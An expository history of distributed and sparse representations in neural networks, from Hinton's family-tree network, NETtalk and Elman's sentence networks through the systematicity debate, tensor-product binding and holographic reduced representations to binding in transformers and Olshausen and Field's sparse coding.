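A hidden unit has no correct activity to compare with. But it affects the error only through the units that it feeds, so its own δ follows from theirs. If hᵢ is the activity of hidden unit *i* and wⱼᵢ is its weight to unit *j*, then

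δᵢ = hᵢ(1 − hᵢ) Σ wⱼᵢδⱼ

with the sum taken over the units that it feeds. The calculation works backwards through the network one layer at a time. Each weight then changes by a small amount proportional to −δ for the receiving unit multiplied by the activity of the sending unit.

The experimenter specifies only the outputs. Training starts from small random weights, and the hidden units come to represent whatever reduces the output error. Hinton did not offer the procedure as a theory of learning in the brain, because it sends signals backwards along every connection, and nothing known in the brain works that way.

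### Two families and 104 facts

Hinton's facts came from two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The trees had the same shape, so every English person had an Italian counterpart. Each fact consisted of a person, a relation and the answer, such as "Colin", "aunt", and his two aunts, Jennifer and Margaret. The twelve relations (father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece) gave 104 facts.

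The network had 24 input units for people and 12 for relations, with one unit for each person or relation. The person units fed a group of 6 hidden units, and the relation units fed another group of 6. Both groups fed a layer of 12 units, which fed a layer of 6, which fed 24 output units, one for each possible answer. Because each person had a separate input unit, Colin's input pattern was no more similar to his sister Charlotte's than to that of anyone in the Italian family. Any similarity between Colin's and Charlotte's patterns in the first group of 6 hidden units therefore had to come from the facts used in training.

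Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts, going through them 1,500 times. By the end, the units for correct answers always had activities above 0.8, and all other output units were below 0.2.

Three of the six person units had clear roles. Unit 1 mainly distinguished English people from Italians. Most of the other units did not encode nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart had very similar patterns. What the network learned about one family could therefore carry over to the other. Unit 2 encoded generation, with an intermediate activity for the middle one, and unit 6 encoded the branch of the family, although neither appeared in the training facts.

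None of the 6 units encoded sex, even though the task involved relations such as mother and uncle. According to Hinton, this is because each of the twelve relations already determines the sex of the answer, so the sex of the person in the question is redundant. Colin and Charlotte, for example, have the same parents, uncles and aunts. They differ only in the questions "brother", which the facts include only for Charlotte, and "sister", which they include only for Colin, so the two could share one pattern without causing errors. By contrast, one of the 6 relation units only predicted the sex of the answer. Hinton expected that a relation such as "spouse", which does not determine the sex of the answer, would have put more pressure on the network to encode the sex of the person in the question.

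Hinton then tested the network on the four facts he had left out, and repeated the procedure from different random weights. One run got all four right and the other got three. An answer counted as right if the correct output unit was above 0.5 and all the others were below 0.5. Simple correlations between inputs and outputs could not have produced these answers, because each person in the test questions had appeared in training with other answers but never with the correct one. Still, the two runs included only eight test questions in total. Hinton noted that he had no general theory of how a network should generalize, and could only show sensible results in particular domains.

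### Why the six units were partly readable

Hinton described each unit by the set of people for whom it is active, and so avoided the question of whether the unit "really" understands what *old* means. In this description, a unit divides the people into two groups, and a good code consists of useful divisions. Units with intermediate activities, such as the one for generation, fit the description only roughly.

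The design of the network made these divisions unusually easy to see. Only one person unit was active at a time, so unit 2's activity for Colin depended only on the weight from Colin's input unit and a threshold. The 24 weights into a unit therefore showed how it responded to every person. Hinton could print all 144 weights into the group of 6 in one figure, with each Italian directly below their English counterpart. He also knew the family trees, and the people in them differed in only a few ways, most of which have ordinary names.

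Hinton also changed the training to make the weights easier to interpret. After every update, he reduced each weight by 0.2%, a method called weight decay. A weight that did nothing to reduce the error shrank towards zero, so the size of each remaining weight showed how useful it was. Hinton interpreted the weights after 1,500 passes through the facts with decay. Without decay, the network needed only 573 passes to reach a negligible error.

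Weight decay shrinks unneeded weights, but it does not encourage the network to give each unit a separate role. It amounts to penalizing the sum of the squared weights, and two weights of *w*/2 together incur half the penalty of one weight of *w*. Hinton found that this sometimes led two units to develop nearly the same weights and share a role. The task also did not require a separate unit for nationality, since the next layer could have read nationality from a combination of units. The readable units were partly a lucky result of a small, tidy problem, and Hinton gave no interpretation for the other three person units.

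### Clusters in NETtalk

In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) described NETtalk, a network whose input was a seven-letter window of English text and whose output was the phoneme, or speech sound, for the middle letter. It had 203 input units (29 for each position in the window), 80 hidden units and 26 output units, with 18,629 adjustable weights and thresholds. The output units represented properties of speech sounds, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate, as well as stress and syllable boundaries.

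The network they analysed pronounced 95% of the phonemes correctly in the 1,000 most common English words. A network with no hidden units levelled off at 82%, which means that much of the task could be done without a hidden layer. On average, about 20% of the hidden units were highly active for a given input, and most of the others were almost inactive. Each input was therefore represented by a group of units, rather than by a single unit or the whole layer. A few units had a clear meaning, such as one that responded only to vowels, but most were involved in several regularities of pronunciation.

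To look beyond single units, Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged the hidden activity for each of 79 letter-to-sound correspondences, such as the letter *c* pronounced as *k*. This gave 79 points in an 80-dimensional activation space. They arranged the points in a tree by hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups until only one is left. The main division completely separated vowels from consonants. Within the vowels, the next division mostly followed the letter, while the consonants grouped more by how similar they sounded.

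They repeated the analysis on three networks that had started from different random weights. The final weights were completely different, and no unit in one network matched a unit in another, but the trees were the same apart from some details. In NETtalk, then, the similarities among patterns over the whole layer were stable across networks, but a description of one network's individual units would not have applied to another.

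However, the tree also depends on what the researcher averages. Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, analysed a version with the same number of hidden units but a separate output unit for each phoneme. He averaged the hidden activity for each of 48 phonemes, regardless of which letters spelled it. Vowels and consonants again formed the two main groups, with two exceptions, but the structure within each group was nearly reversed from the earlier tree. The vowels now grouped by where the tongue is in the mouth and how high it is, and the consonants mostly grouped by letter.

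Rosenberg summarized the network's patterns for ten vowels with three numbers each, using factor analysis, which explains many correlated measurements with a few underlying ones. From these numbers he could predict the textbook values for tongue position (front or back) and tongue height, with a correlation of 0.96 for both. This looked like a discovery about speech, since neither the network's input nor its output described the position of the tongue.

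Rosenberg then ran a similar analysis without the network, using only how often a dictionary spells each vowel sound with each letter. The spellings alone predicted front-to-back position with a correlation of 0.95. Vowels that sound alike tend to share spellings, so much of the hidden layer's apparent arrangement of vowels by tongue position could have come from its input. Tongue height may be an exception, since the spellings predicted it with a correlation of only 0.79, which was not statistically significant with ten vowels. He suggested that predicting height may require several letters at once.

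His control is important because inputs that cluster together, by producing similar patterns in a hidden layer, may have been similar before the network processed them.

### Directions in Elman's sentence networks

Jeffrey Elman trained networks to predict the next word from a sequence presented one word at a time. Each word has its own input unit, so nothing in the input shows that "boys" is a plural noun. After each word, the network copies its hidden activities into context units, which feed back into the hidden layer along with the next word. The hidden pattern therefore reflects both the current word and the words before it.

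In 1990, Elman trained such a network on sentences of two or three words. Clustering showed that its patterns separated nouns from verbs, animate nouns from inanimate ones, and human nouns from non-human ones. These are fixed properties of words, but a word's grammatical role also depends on context, since "window" is the object in "the boy broke the window" and the subject in "the window broke". In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (1991), Elman therefore trained a network with 70 hidden units on sentences with relative clauses, such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats". Its predictions on new sentences were close to the actual probabilities of the next word.

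Elman thought that clustering showed the hidden layer too indirectly and revealed little about how it changes from word to word. He also had no reason to expect the interesting dimensions to line up with single units; he called a representation distributed when they did not. He therefore used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in activation space along which the patterns vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on, until there are as many directions as units. He could then plot how the hidden pattern moved along a chosen component as the network processed a sentence.

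The second component varied with whether the subject of the main clause was singular or plural. Elman compared two sentences that had not appeared in training, "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy". Their paths stayed apart along this component through the relative clause, where the words are identical, and came together after the main verb, when the number of the subject no longer matters.

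The first and third components together separated subjects from objects, and verbs that need an object from verbs that cannot take one. The fourth separated nouns from verbs. In the plane of the first and eleventh components, each relative clause traced a path similar to that of the main clause but shifted to one side, and further clauses inside it were shifted again. This code for depth of nesting became unreliable after about three levels.

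Meaning in this network was easier to find in directions than in units. The eleventh component mattered for grammar even though ten others accounted for more of the variation, so the amount of variation along a direction is a poor guide to its importance for grammar. The first component appeared in the plots of both verb type and clause depth, which suggests that components, like units, mixed different kinds of information. Elman's plots show what information the patterns contain, and the timing of the information about number suggests that the network uses it. He did not test this by changing the activity along a component and checking whether the predictions changed.

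### Bands of activity

Michael Dawson's group at the University of Alberta returned to single units, but used a different kind, called a "value unit", whose activity follows a bell curve. It is highest when the total input is near a particular value and falls towards zero as the input moves away in either direction. Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues (1995), in *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands*, trained a network of value units to identify the type of a logic problem and whether its conclusion was valid. For each hidden unit, they plotted one dot for every training problem, placed according to the unit's activity on that problem. The dots fell into bands with gaps between them.

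The researchers then looked for properties that all the problems in a band shared. Some bands corresponded to a logical connective, such as "or", and others to a relation between the variables in the problem. A single unit in these networks could have several bands, each with its own meaning, so an investigator had to label ranges of the unit's activity rather than the unit as a whole.

Piercey and Dawson (1999, *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*) later applied the method to a version of Hinton's task with six families of the same shape. Their network had 21 input units, 6 hidden units and 9 output units, and learned all 312 facts. One hidden unit had six bands, one for each family. Another had one band containing every question with a male answer, while the questions with a female answer fell into eight other bands. These results are less striking than Hinton's because the input code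 already gave the family, sex and generation of each person.

Most of the bands did not identify one person. For the question of who Victoria's father is, the four hidden units that dealt with positions in the tree each fell into a band that fitted several questions. One band contained only questions about the parents of a woman in Victoria's position, and another contained all the questions with male answers. Only one position in the tree fitted all four bands. Piercey and Dawson describe this as coarse coding, though in this example those two bands would have been enough to identify the position. They also warn against reading too much into a band with a clear label. Two hidden units carried information about the family, and the network needed both to produce the right output, even when one of them was in a band that meant "family 5".

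### Similarity without parts

Clustering and principal components could show that a hidden layer was organized, but neither could reliably divide a pattern into the independent features that make it up. Suppose the patterns for a group of people differ in nationality and, independently, in generation. A clustering tree has to divide them by one property first. If nationality makes the bigger difference, the tree separates the oldest English people from the oldest Italians. It then divides each nationality by generation, but doesn't show that both divisions reflect the same property.

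Principal components can represent two independent properties at once, but they may be the wrong ones. Let two features have independent strengths *a* and *b* that vary equally, and let the network represent them along directions **u** and **v** of length 1, at an angle of 60° to each other. Each pattern is then

**h** = *a***u** + *b***v**

The first principal component lies along **u** + **v**, halfway between the two features, because the patterns vary most in that direction. The second must be at right angles to the first, so it lies along **u** − **v**. A pattern's position is about 0.87(*a* + *b*) along the first component and 0.5(*a* − *b*) along the second. Together the components describe the data perfectly, but neither corresponds to a feature because each depends on both *a* and *b*.

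Even when **u** and **v** are perpendicular, principal component analysis may not identify them. If the two features vary equally, the patterns vary by the same amount in every direction in the plane, so the method cannot distinguish **u** and **v** from any other perpendicular pair. Choosing a pair requires a further assumption. Rosenberg's factor analysis included a step of this kind, which rotated the factors until each was strongly connected with a few vowels and weakly connected with the rest. In the 1990s, researchers developed a more general approach that assumes each feature is usually absent, which can identify directions that principal component analysis cannot. It also allows more directions than there are units, whereas Elman's 70 hidden units could have at most 70 principal components, however many features they represented.

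## Disputes over structure, binding and single-unit codes from 1988

Elman built his sentence networks while researchers were arguing over whether distributed patterns could represent sentences at all. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised connectionism, the programme of explaining thought with networks of simple units. They held that a mind made of distributed patterns could not think the way people do. Other critics asked how a network could keep apart several patterns that were active at once, and some psychologists argued for a return to single units with fixed meanings.

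### The systematicity argument

Fodor, a philosopher, and Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, accepted that a network could run a symbol system, much as circuits run a computer program. They also agreed with connectionists that the mind contains representations. The two sides disagreed about how representations relate to one another. One representation can cause another in a connectionist network, but in what Fodor and Pylyshyn call a Classical system, it can also be part of another.

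To infer "A" from "A and B", a network might use one node for "A and B" that excites another node for "A". The first node's label contains the letter A, but the node does not contain the second node, and the network would run the same way under any labels. A Classical machine writes the string "A&B" and has a rule that turns any string of the form P&Q into P. The rule works however complicated P and Q are, because it depends only on the string's structure.

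The argument against networks then runs as follows:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity.
2. The way the mind represents thoughts has to explain this. Someone who had memorised a phrase book could know one sentence and not the other, since each entry is separate, but no native speaker is like that.
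3. If the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, whoever can form one can form the other.
4. The representations in a connectionist network have no parts of this kind, so a network that could represent one thought but not the other would be perfectly possible.

An older argument assumed that people can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences. Rumelhart and McClelland had rejected this assumption, pointing out how badly people cope with sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn found this reply weak because "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat" also nests one clause in another but is easy to understand. They still preferred the argument from systematicity, which needs only short sentences.

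Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a distributed code does not escape the fourth step, because although a pattern over many units has parts, those parts are not constituents. If "has a handle" is one of the microfeatures in the pattern for "cup", it describes cups, but it is not a constituent of "cup" in the way that the word "Mary" is a constituent of "John loves Mary".

They also considered the proposal by Hinton and colleagues to represent George with one pattern when he acts and another when he is acted upon. Under this scheme, "John loves Mary" becomes the features John-as-agent, loves, and Mary-as-patient. But "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" then has the same features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", because nothing in Mary-as-patient shows whether she is loved or hated. More specific features, such as being the one who loves Mary, would fix this, but the network would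 then need about as many primitive features as there are sentences.

Fodor and Pylyshyn saw no way to get structure out of a network except by using it to build a symbol system. This left connectionists with a dilemma, which *Systematicity redux* still defended in 2009. If networks cannot explain systematicity, they fail as a theory of the mind, and if they explain it by implementing symbols, they are not an alternative to the symbolic theory.

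### Multiplying roles by fillers

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist at the University of Colorado, began his work on structure in response to this attack. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), he treats a sentence as a set of roles, such as agent and patient, each with a filler. Fillers and roles both have distributed patterns. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every activity in the filler's pattern by every activity in the role's pattern, and gives each product its own "binding unit". The pattern for the sentence is the sum of its bindings.

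Suppose there are two filler units and two role units. Let John be (1, 2), the girl (3, 1), the agent role (1, 1) and the patient role (1, −1). This example leaves out the verb, which would need its own role.

| Binding unit | John as agent | Girl as patient | "John loves the girl" | "The girl loves John" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler 1 × role 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Filler 1 × role 2 | 1 | −3 | −2 | 2 |
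| Filler 2 × role 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Filler 2 × role 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Simply adding the patterns for John and the girl would give (4, 3) for both sentences. The binding units distinguish the two sentences, and each unit helps represent both people.

The procedure Smolensky calls unbinding finds the agent by multiplying each binding unit's activity by the matching element of the agent pattern, then adding the products for each filler unit. For "John loves the girl", this gives 4·1 + (−2)·1 = 2 for the first filler unit and 3·1 + 1·1 = 4 for the second. Dividing by the squared length of the agent pattern, which is 2, gives (1, 2), the pattern for John. The same steps with the patient pattern give (6, 2)/2 = (3, 1), the pattern for the girl.

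Smolensky's binding method uses the same arithmetic as Kohonen's memory. Roles serve as the keys and fillers as the stored data, but the products are unit activities instead of connection weights. Overlapping roles therefore cause the same crosstalk, and adjusted keys remove it in the same way. Smolensky proves that fillers can be recovered exactly whenever no role pattern is a weighted sum of the others, which requires at least as many role units as roles in use.

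This method requires one binding unit for every pair of filler and role units. With 100 filler units and 10 role units, a sentence takes 1,000 binding units. When a whole sentence fills a role in a larger one, as in "Jacques was annoyed that Tony helped George", each further level multiplies the number by 10, so four levels in total take a million units.

Holding two structures at once can also bring back the confusion that Fodor and Pylyshyn described. If the roles are "first letter" and "second letter", adding the patterns for the strings *ab* and *cd* gives the same total as adding those for *ad* and *cb*. Smolensky points out that roles such as "followed by *b*" avoid this. But roles based on neighbours cause another confusion, because *aaa* and *aaaa* contain the same set of bindings.

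Several earlier networks are special cases of the tensor product. NETtalk's input units, one for each letter in each position, form a tensor product with local codes for both fillers and roles. Hinton's 1981 memory had distributed fillers and local roles, because each role had its own group of units. According to Smolensky, the local and distributed versions can behave identically if every unit simply adds up its inputs, though damage and learning affect them differently. The equivalence fails when the units are nonlinear.

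Smolensky wanted patterns that could be described symbolically but that the network processed by satisfying many weak constraints at once. He did not want to run a symbolic program on a network, because he thought the result would be as brittle as the original program.

### Plate's compressed version

Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, keeps the width fixed. His method binds two vectors of *n* numbers into a third vector of *n* numbers by circular convolution, which forms the same *n*² products as Smolensky's method and then adds them together in *n* groups:

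tⱼ = Σ cₖxⱼ₋ₖ

The sum runs over *k*, and the subscripts wrap around, so with three units t₀ = c₀x₀ + c₂x₁ + c₁x₂. Because the result is no longer than the vectors it combines, it can serve as a part in a larger structure. This made concrete the "reduced descriptions" that Hinton had only sketched.

Recovering **x** uses a similar sum, yⱼ = Σ cₖtₖ₊ⱼ. Suppose every number in the vectors is random, with mean zero and variance 1/*n*. Then yⱼ contains xⱼ multiplied by Σcₖ², which is close to 1, plus *n*(*n* − 1) unwanted products of three random numbers. Each has a variance of 1/*n*³, so their total variance is (*n* − 1)/*n*², almost exactly the variance of xⱼ, and the noise is about as large as the signal even with a single pair in memory.

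The noise is tolerable because the network only has to recognise the vector. With one pair stored, the cosine between the recovered vector and the right one is about 0.71. Each further pair adds about as much noise again, so the cosine falls to about 0.5 with three pairs. Two unrelated random vectors of 512 numbers typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so a separate "clean-up" memory that holds all the known items can pick out the right one. Plate estimates that 512 numbers can comfortably hold three pairs drawn from 1,024 items. An uncompressed tensor product of the same vectors would need 262,144 units.

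Plate acknowledges that his calculation assumes random vectors, while much of the appeal of the 1986 account came from patterns whose individual units stand for meaningful properties. His method also requires cleanup, because each time the network extracts a part from a structure, it gets a noisy copy of the part.

### Is John still in there?

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered Smolensky in 1990. Aydede, in *Language of Thought* (1997), quotes their central condition, that one expression is a Classical constituent of another only if the first physically occurs whenever the second does. The written sentence "John loves the girl" contains the word "John", but John's pattern, (1, 2), does not appear among the binding activities 4, −2, 3 and 1. Fodor and McLaughlin argued that Smolensky had confused representing a structure with having one. They concluded that the absent pattern could not cause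 anything, so the network could not process the sentence according to its parts.

This conclusion does not seem to follow, because the filler of the agent role affects what later units receive even if its pattern never appears separately. A later unit with a weight of 1 from each of the first two binding units receives twice the first number in the agent's pattern, whoever the agent is. It receives 2 when John is the agent and 6 when the girl is.

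Aydede also finds no proof that a network needs explicit parts to be sensitive to structure. He treats this as an open empirical question and cites David Chalmers, who claimed as a counterexample a network that turned encoded active sentences into passive ones without first unpacking them. But Aydede denies that such a network would refute Fodor. The usual arguments for a language of thought require representations with a combinatorial structure and processes sensitive to that structure, but do not specify how the parts are physically stored. On this view, a working tensor product network would be a new kind of language of thought.

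In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) objected that Smolensky's vectors encode Classical trees. He asked how those trees could explain systematicity without also being among its causes.

Fodor and McLaughlin also argued that a good theory should make it a law that minds are systematic, and that a network that *can* be systematic does not meet this standard. Someone could build a tensor product network that binds John only to the agent role. Robert Hadley, who disputes the argument, doubts that any existing connectionist system would do better than Smolensky's by this standard. Symbol systems have a similar problem, since a programmer could write a grammar in which "John" may only be a subject. Constituents and tensor products both make systematicity easy to arrange, but neither guarantees it.

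### The superposition catastrophe

The neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg described a problem that arises even when a network does not represent sentences. If two patterns are active over the same units, the network contains only their sum, and many different pairs may have that sum. He called this the "superposition catastrophe", using "superposition" to mean the addition of patterns that are active at the same moment. In recent work on language models, the word means storing features along overlapping directions, whether or not they occur together.

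The problem is worse for some codes than for others. As Smolensky notes, different combinations always have different sums if no pattern is a weighted sum of the others, but a layer of *n* units can have at most *n* such patterns. Shared parts can make confusion unavoidable, as with the strings *ab* and *cd* when the roles are positions, or the two dots in a plane from the 1986 chapter.

Von der Malsburg proposed in 1981 that the timing of firing could indicate which features belong to the same object. With a red triangle and a blue square in view, the "red" and "triangle" units would fire in step, and the "blue" and "square" units would fire together at other moments.

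O'Reilly and Busby, in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations* (2001), argue that binding does not require timing. They argue that the problem arises only if the network encodes colour and shape entirely separately, and that encoding combinations is wasteful only if each one needs its own unit. In their example, with three colours and three shapes, two objects that differ in both can form 18 displays. Six units, one for each colour and shape, produce only nine patterns, each shared by two displays. A seventh unit that responds to a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle is on for exactly one display in each pair, so the network can distinguish all 18. The saving is small at this size, because nine units, one for each combination, would also have worked.

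Their larger test used a network with 200 hidden units. Its input was a 4-by-4 grid containing two objects, one beside or above the other, each a pattern with two of eight features active. The network had to identify the object at a given location, the location of a given object, or the relation between the two objects. It had only one group of units for identifying an object, so it could not avoid the problem by giving each object a separate slot.

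There were 62,400 possible displays of the familiar objects. After training on about a quarter of them, the network was roughly 95% correct for familiar objects in new locations. After training on a tenth, it was about 80% correct. For two objects it had never seen, errors levelled off at about 15%. Many hidden units responded to combinations of object, location and relation, while others responded to location or object features alone.

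These results show that a network can learn to bind features without a unit for each combination and can apply what it learns to new objects. But the new objects were new pairings of familiar features, and no display contained more than two objects. O'Reilly and Busby's preferred algorithm, which combines error correction with Hebbian learning and competition between units, made about half as many errors as one that used error correction alone. They did not think such codes would be enough for the brain, and expected attention to help by selecting one object at a time.

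### The case for selective units

A local code avoids the superposition catastrophe because each item has its own unit, so two items can be active at once and remain distinct. In 2000 the psychologist Mike Page published a "localist manifesto" that defended local codes in models of the mind. His localist models have distributed patterns in some layers, but they also contain a unit for each familiar word or face. Such a unit can respond partly to similar items, so the model can generalise. Adding an item need not disturb the old ones, whereas networks with heavily overlapping patterns often lose earlier learning when they train on something new.

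Recordings from the human brain soon gave the localists evidence to cite. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported on eight patients with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, to find where their seizures began. The researchers showed each patient roughly 90 pictures, then showed several different views of whatever had produced a response. They recorded 993 units, each a single neuron or a few neurons whose signals they could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to a particular person, landmark, animal or object across different views. One neuron fired for pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own but not for pictures of her with Brad Pitt. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name.

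In 2009, Jeffrey Bowers used findings like these to argue that grandmother cells are biologically plausible. Under his definition, a grandmother cell can respond weakly to several things and still represent only one, just as the unit for a word in a localist model becomes partly active when a similar word appears.

A test with about 100 pictures cannot show that a neuron stands for only one thing. A neuron that responds to one in 200 familiar things would usually respond to one picture in such a test or to none, but if the person knows 20,000 things, about 100 of them would activate it. In 2006 Stephen Waydo, Quiroga and colleagues made a similar calculation from the recordings and estimated that each neuron responds to between 50 and 150 of the things a person recognises, which is a sparse distributed code. Quiroga's group had also found neurons that responded to two related people, such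 as Aniston and her co-star Lisa Kudrow.

David Plaut and James McClelland replied to Bowers in 2010 that he had taken too narrow a view of distributed codes, which can include highly selective units. They saw a deeper problem in that localist theory does not specify which things the brain should have units for, such as a person, her face, or a character she plays.

Bowers and colleagues answered in 2014 by training recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, to hold words in short-term memory and reproduce them. When a network had to hold several words at once over the same hidden units, some of those units came to respond to only one letter or word. The more words it had to hold at once, the more of these selective units it learned. The networks learned these local codes by the same kind of error correction that had produced distributed codes in Hinton's and Elman's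 work.

A case with three units suggests why. If three words have the patterns 110, 101 and 011, and a unit can only be on or off, activating any two words together produces 111, whereas with one unit per word each pair produces a different pattern. The simulations therefore support a narrower claim than the manifesto's, that there is more reason for networks to develop selective units where they must keep several items active at once in the same set of units than elsewhere.

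### Binding in language models

Most current language models are transformers, which partly avoid this problem. A transformer keeps a separate vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and its attention layers copy information from one token's vector to another's. John and the girl can therefore have different vectors, but the model still has to represent which of them loves the other.

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt (2023) studied texts that pair several things with their properties, such as a green square and a blue circle. They found that the model marks each pair with a shared vector, called a "binding ID", adding one to the tokens for "green" and "square" and a different one to those for "blue" and "circle". When they altered these vectors, the model's answers changed as if the text had paired the items differently, which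 is stronger evidence than showing that a probe can read the pairing. The mechanism appeared in every sufficiently large model they tested from the Pythia and LLaMA families. It resembles von der Malsburg's proposal, except that a direction in activation space marks the pairing instead of a firing time.

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, point out that such tags could be hard to find with the usual tools. A tag only has to differ from the others in the same text, so it may have no fixed meaning across texts. A method that looks for directions with a consistent meaning could miss it.

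Their survey also describes a cheaper relative of the tensor product. To represent the ordered pair (**x**, **y**), multiply each vector by its own fixed matrix and add:

**r** = A**x** + B**y**

Swapping **x** and **y** generally changes the result, and **r** is no wider than **x**. This adds interference, because the layer must represent two versions of every feature. The operation is close to what an attention layer does when it transforms one token's vector and adds it to another's. It can represent a tree when applied repeatedly.

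If models do work this way, a single concept will have several directions. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a model with a direction **v** for toxic content. A layer that adds information about the previous word would create a second direction, A**v**, meaning that the previous word was toxic. They call these duplicates "echo features". A probe might detect toxicity well from A**v**, but changing the model's behaviour might require altering mostly **v**. Compressed tensor products would make the problem worse, since *m* features could produce up to *m*² combined directions, many of them too rare to find.

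Wattenberg and Viégas describe these consequences as conjectures, and the evidence they cite is mixed. One study found signs of tensor products in recurrent networks, but another found little sign of such binding in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In BERT, an earlier language model, a fixed linear transformation maps the vectors for a sentence's words so that the squared distance between two words approximates the number of steps between them in the grammatical tree. Information about structure can therefore lie in the differences between tokens, where analyzing one token at a time would miss it.

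Later work suggests that models combine several methods. In *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger tested nine language models on ten binding tasks. Given "Ann loves pie" among other such facts and asked who loves pie, a model can find Ann by the position of her fact in the list. This method worked well for short lists but became unreliable in the middle of longer ones. The models then also relied on the paired word, "pie", and on a direct pointer to "Ann". A simple causal model combining all three methods matched the language models' predictions with 95% agreement.

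## Sparse coding and the mathematics of recovery, 1990 to 2006

The recordings from patients with epilepsy suggested a code between the two extremes, in which each neuron responds to perhaps a hundred of the things a person recognises. In 1990, Peter Földiák had already described a network that learns such a code. Work on these sparse codes, in which only a small fraction of the units are active at any time, later led to a method for finding features that overlap and outnumber the units.

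### Between one unit and half of them

With 100 binary units, a local code has 100 patterns, and a sparse code with five active units per pattern has about 75 million. A dense code, with about half the units active, has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, considers most of the increase from sparse to dense useless, because no animal meets that many situations. Földiák and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, estimate that about 40 binary neurons could give every moment of a lifetime its own pattern.

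The useless capacity of a dense code comes with greater overlap between patterns. Two random patterns with five of 100 units active share 0.25 active units on average, while two with 50 active share 25. Crosstalk in an associative memory grows with this overlap. Rolls and Treves (1990) found that sparse coding increases the number of independent associations that a memory of linear neurons can store. A single threshold unit can also compute a larger fraction of all possible groupings from a sparse code than from a dense one such as Thorpe's highly distributed code.

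Sparse codes can also represent a few items at once. If three of the five-unit patterns are active together, they turn on at most 15 units, and the chance that these include all five units of a particular absent item is about 1 in 25,000. Ten items turn on about 40 units, and the chance rises to about 1 in 115. With millions of possible items, even three active items would produce many of these false matches, which Földiák calls "ghosts". The network can avoid them only if it uses a small part of its capacity.

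Földiák's 1990 network learned a sparse code with three simple rules. Let yᵢ be 1 when output unit *i* is active and 0 otherwise, and let *p* be the fraction of the time that each unit should be active. After each input, the network makes these changes:

- Whenever a unit is active, its incoming weights move towards the current input. This is a form of Hebb's rule.
- The inhibition between units *i* and *j* changes in proportion to yᵢyⱼ − p². Two independent units would be active together a fraction p² of the time, so units that coincide more often than this come to inhibit each other more strongly.
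- The threshold of unit *i* changes in proportion to yᵢ − p, so a unit that is active too often becomes harder to activate.

Akira Date's lecture notes on the network (2005) describe a test with 64 input units, arranged as an 8-by-8 image, and 16 output units. The images were made from 16 possible lines, eight horizontal and eight vertical. After learning, each output unit responded to one line, although the training images mostly showed lines in combination.

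The units' selectivity for lines matters here as much as the code's sparseness. Földiák points out that a code could assign each item a random small set of units and be just as sparse, but its patterns would show only which item is present. Units that stand for meaningful properties also allow the kind of generalisation that Hinton and colleagues described in their example about apes. A penalty on activity is not enough to produce such a code. Földiák and Endres note that if all units have identical activities, each may be silent most of the time, yet the code is nearly useless. A learning rule must therefore also require the code to preserve information about the input.

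### Olshausen and Field's image patches

Olshausen and Field (1996) turned these two requirements into an explicit objective in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*. They wanted to explain why each simple cell in the primary visual cortex responds to edges or bars at a particular position, orientation and scale.

Their model treats a small patch of an image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns:

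I(x, y) = a₁φ₁(x, y) + a₂φ₂(x, y) + …

Here I(x, y) is the brightness at each pixel. The patterns φᵢ, now usually called dictionary elements, are the same for every patch, and the coefficients aᵢ change from patch to patch. Learning consists of minimising

E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σ aᵢφᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, summed over the pixels. The second is a penalty on the coefficients, where λ sets the weight given to sparsity and σ is a scaling constant. Olshausen and Field tried |x|, log(1 + x²) and −e^(−x²) for S(x), with similar results. All three penalties are lower when a few coefficients account for the activity. With |x|, for example, the coefficients (1, 0) have a penalty of 1, while (0.71, 0.71), a vector of about the same length, has a penalty of about 1.4.

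The procedure alternates between two steps. With the dictionary fixed, it finds the best coefficients for each patch by letting every aᵢ change at the rate

bᵢ − Σ Cᵢⱼaⱼ − (λ/σ) S′(aᵢ/σ)

until it settles. The number bᵢ is the dot product of element *i* with the patch, and Cᵢⱼ is the dot product of elements *i* and *j*. A coefficient therefore grows when its element matches the patch and shrinks when overlapping elements already account for the same part of it, while the penalty pulls it towards zero.

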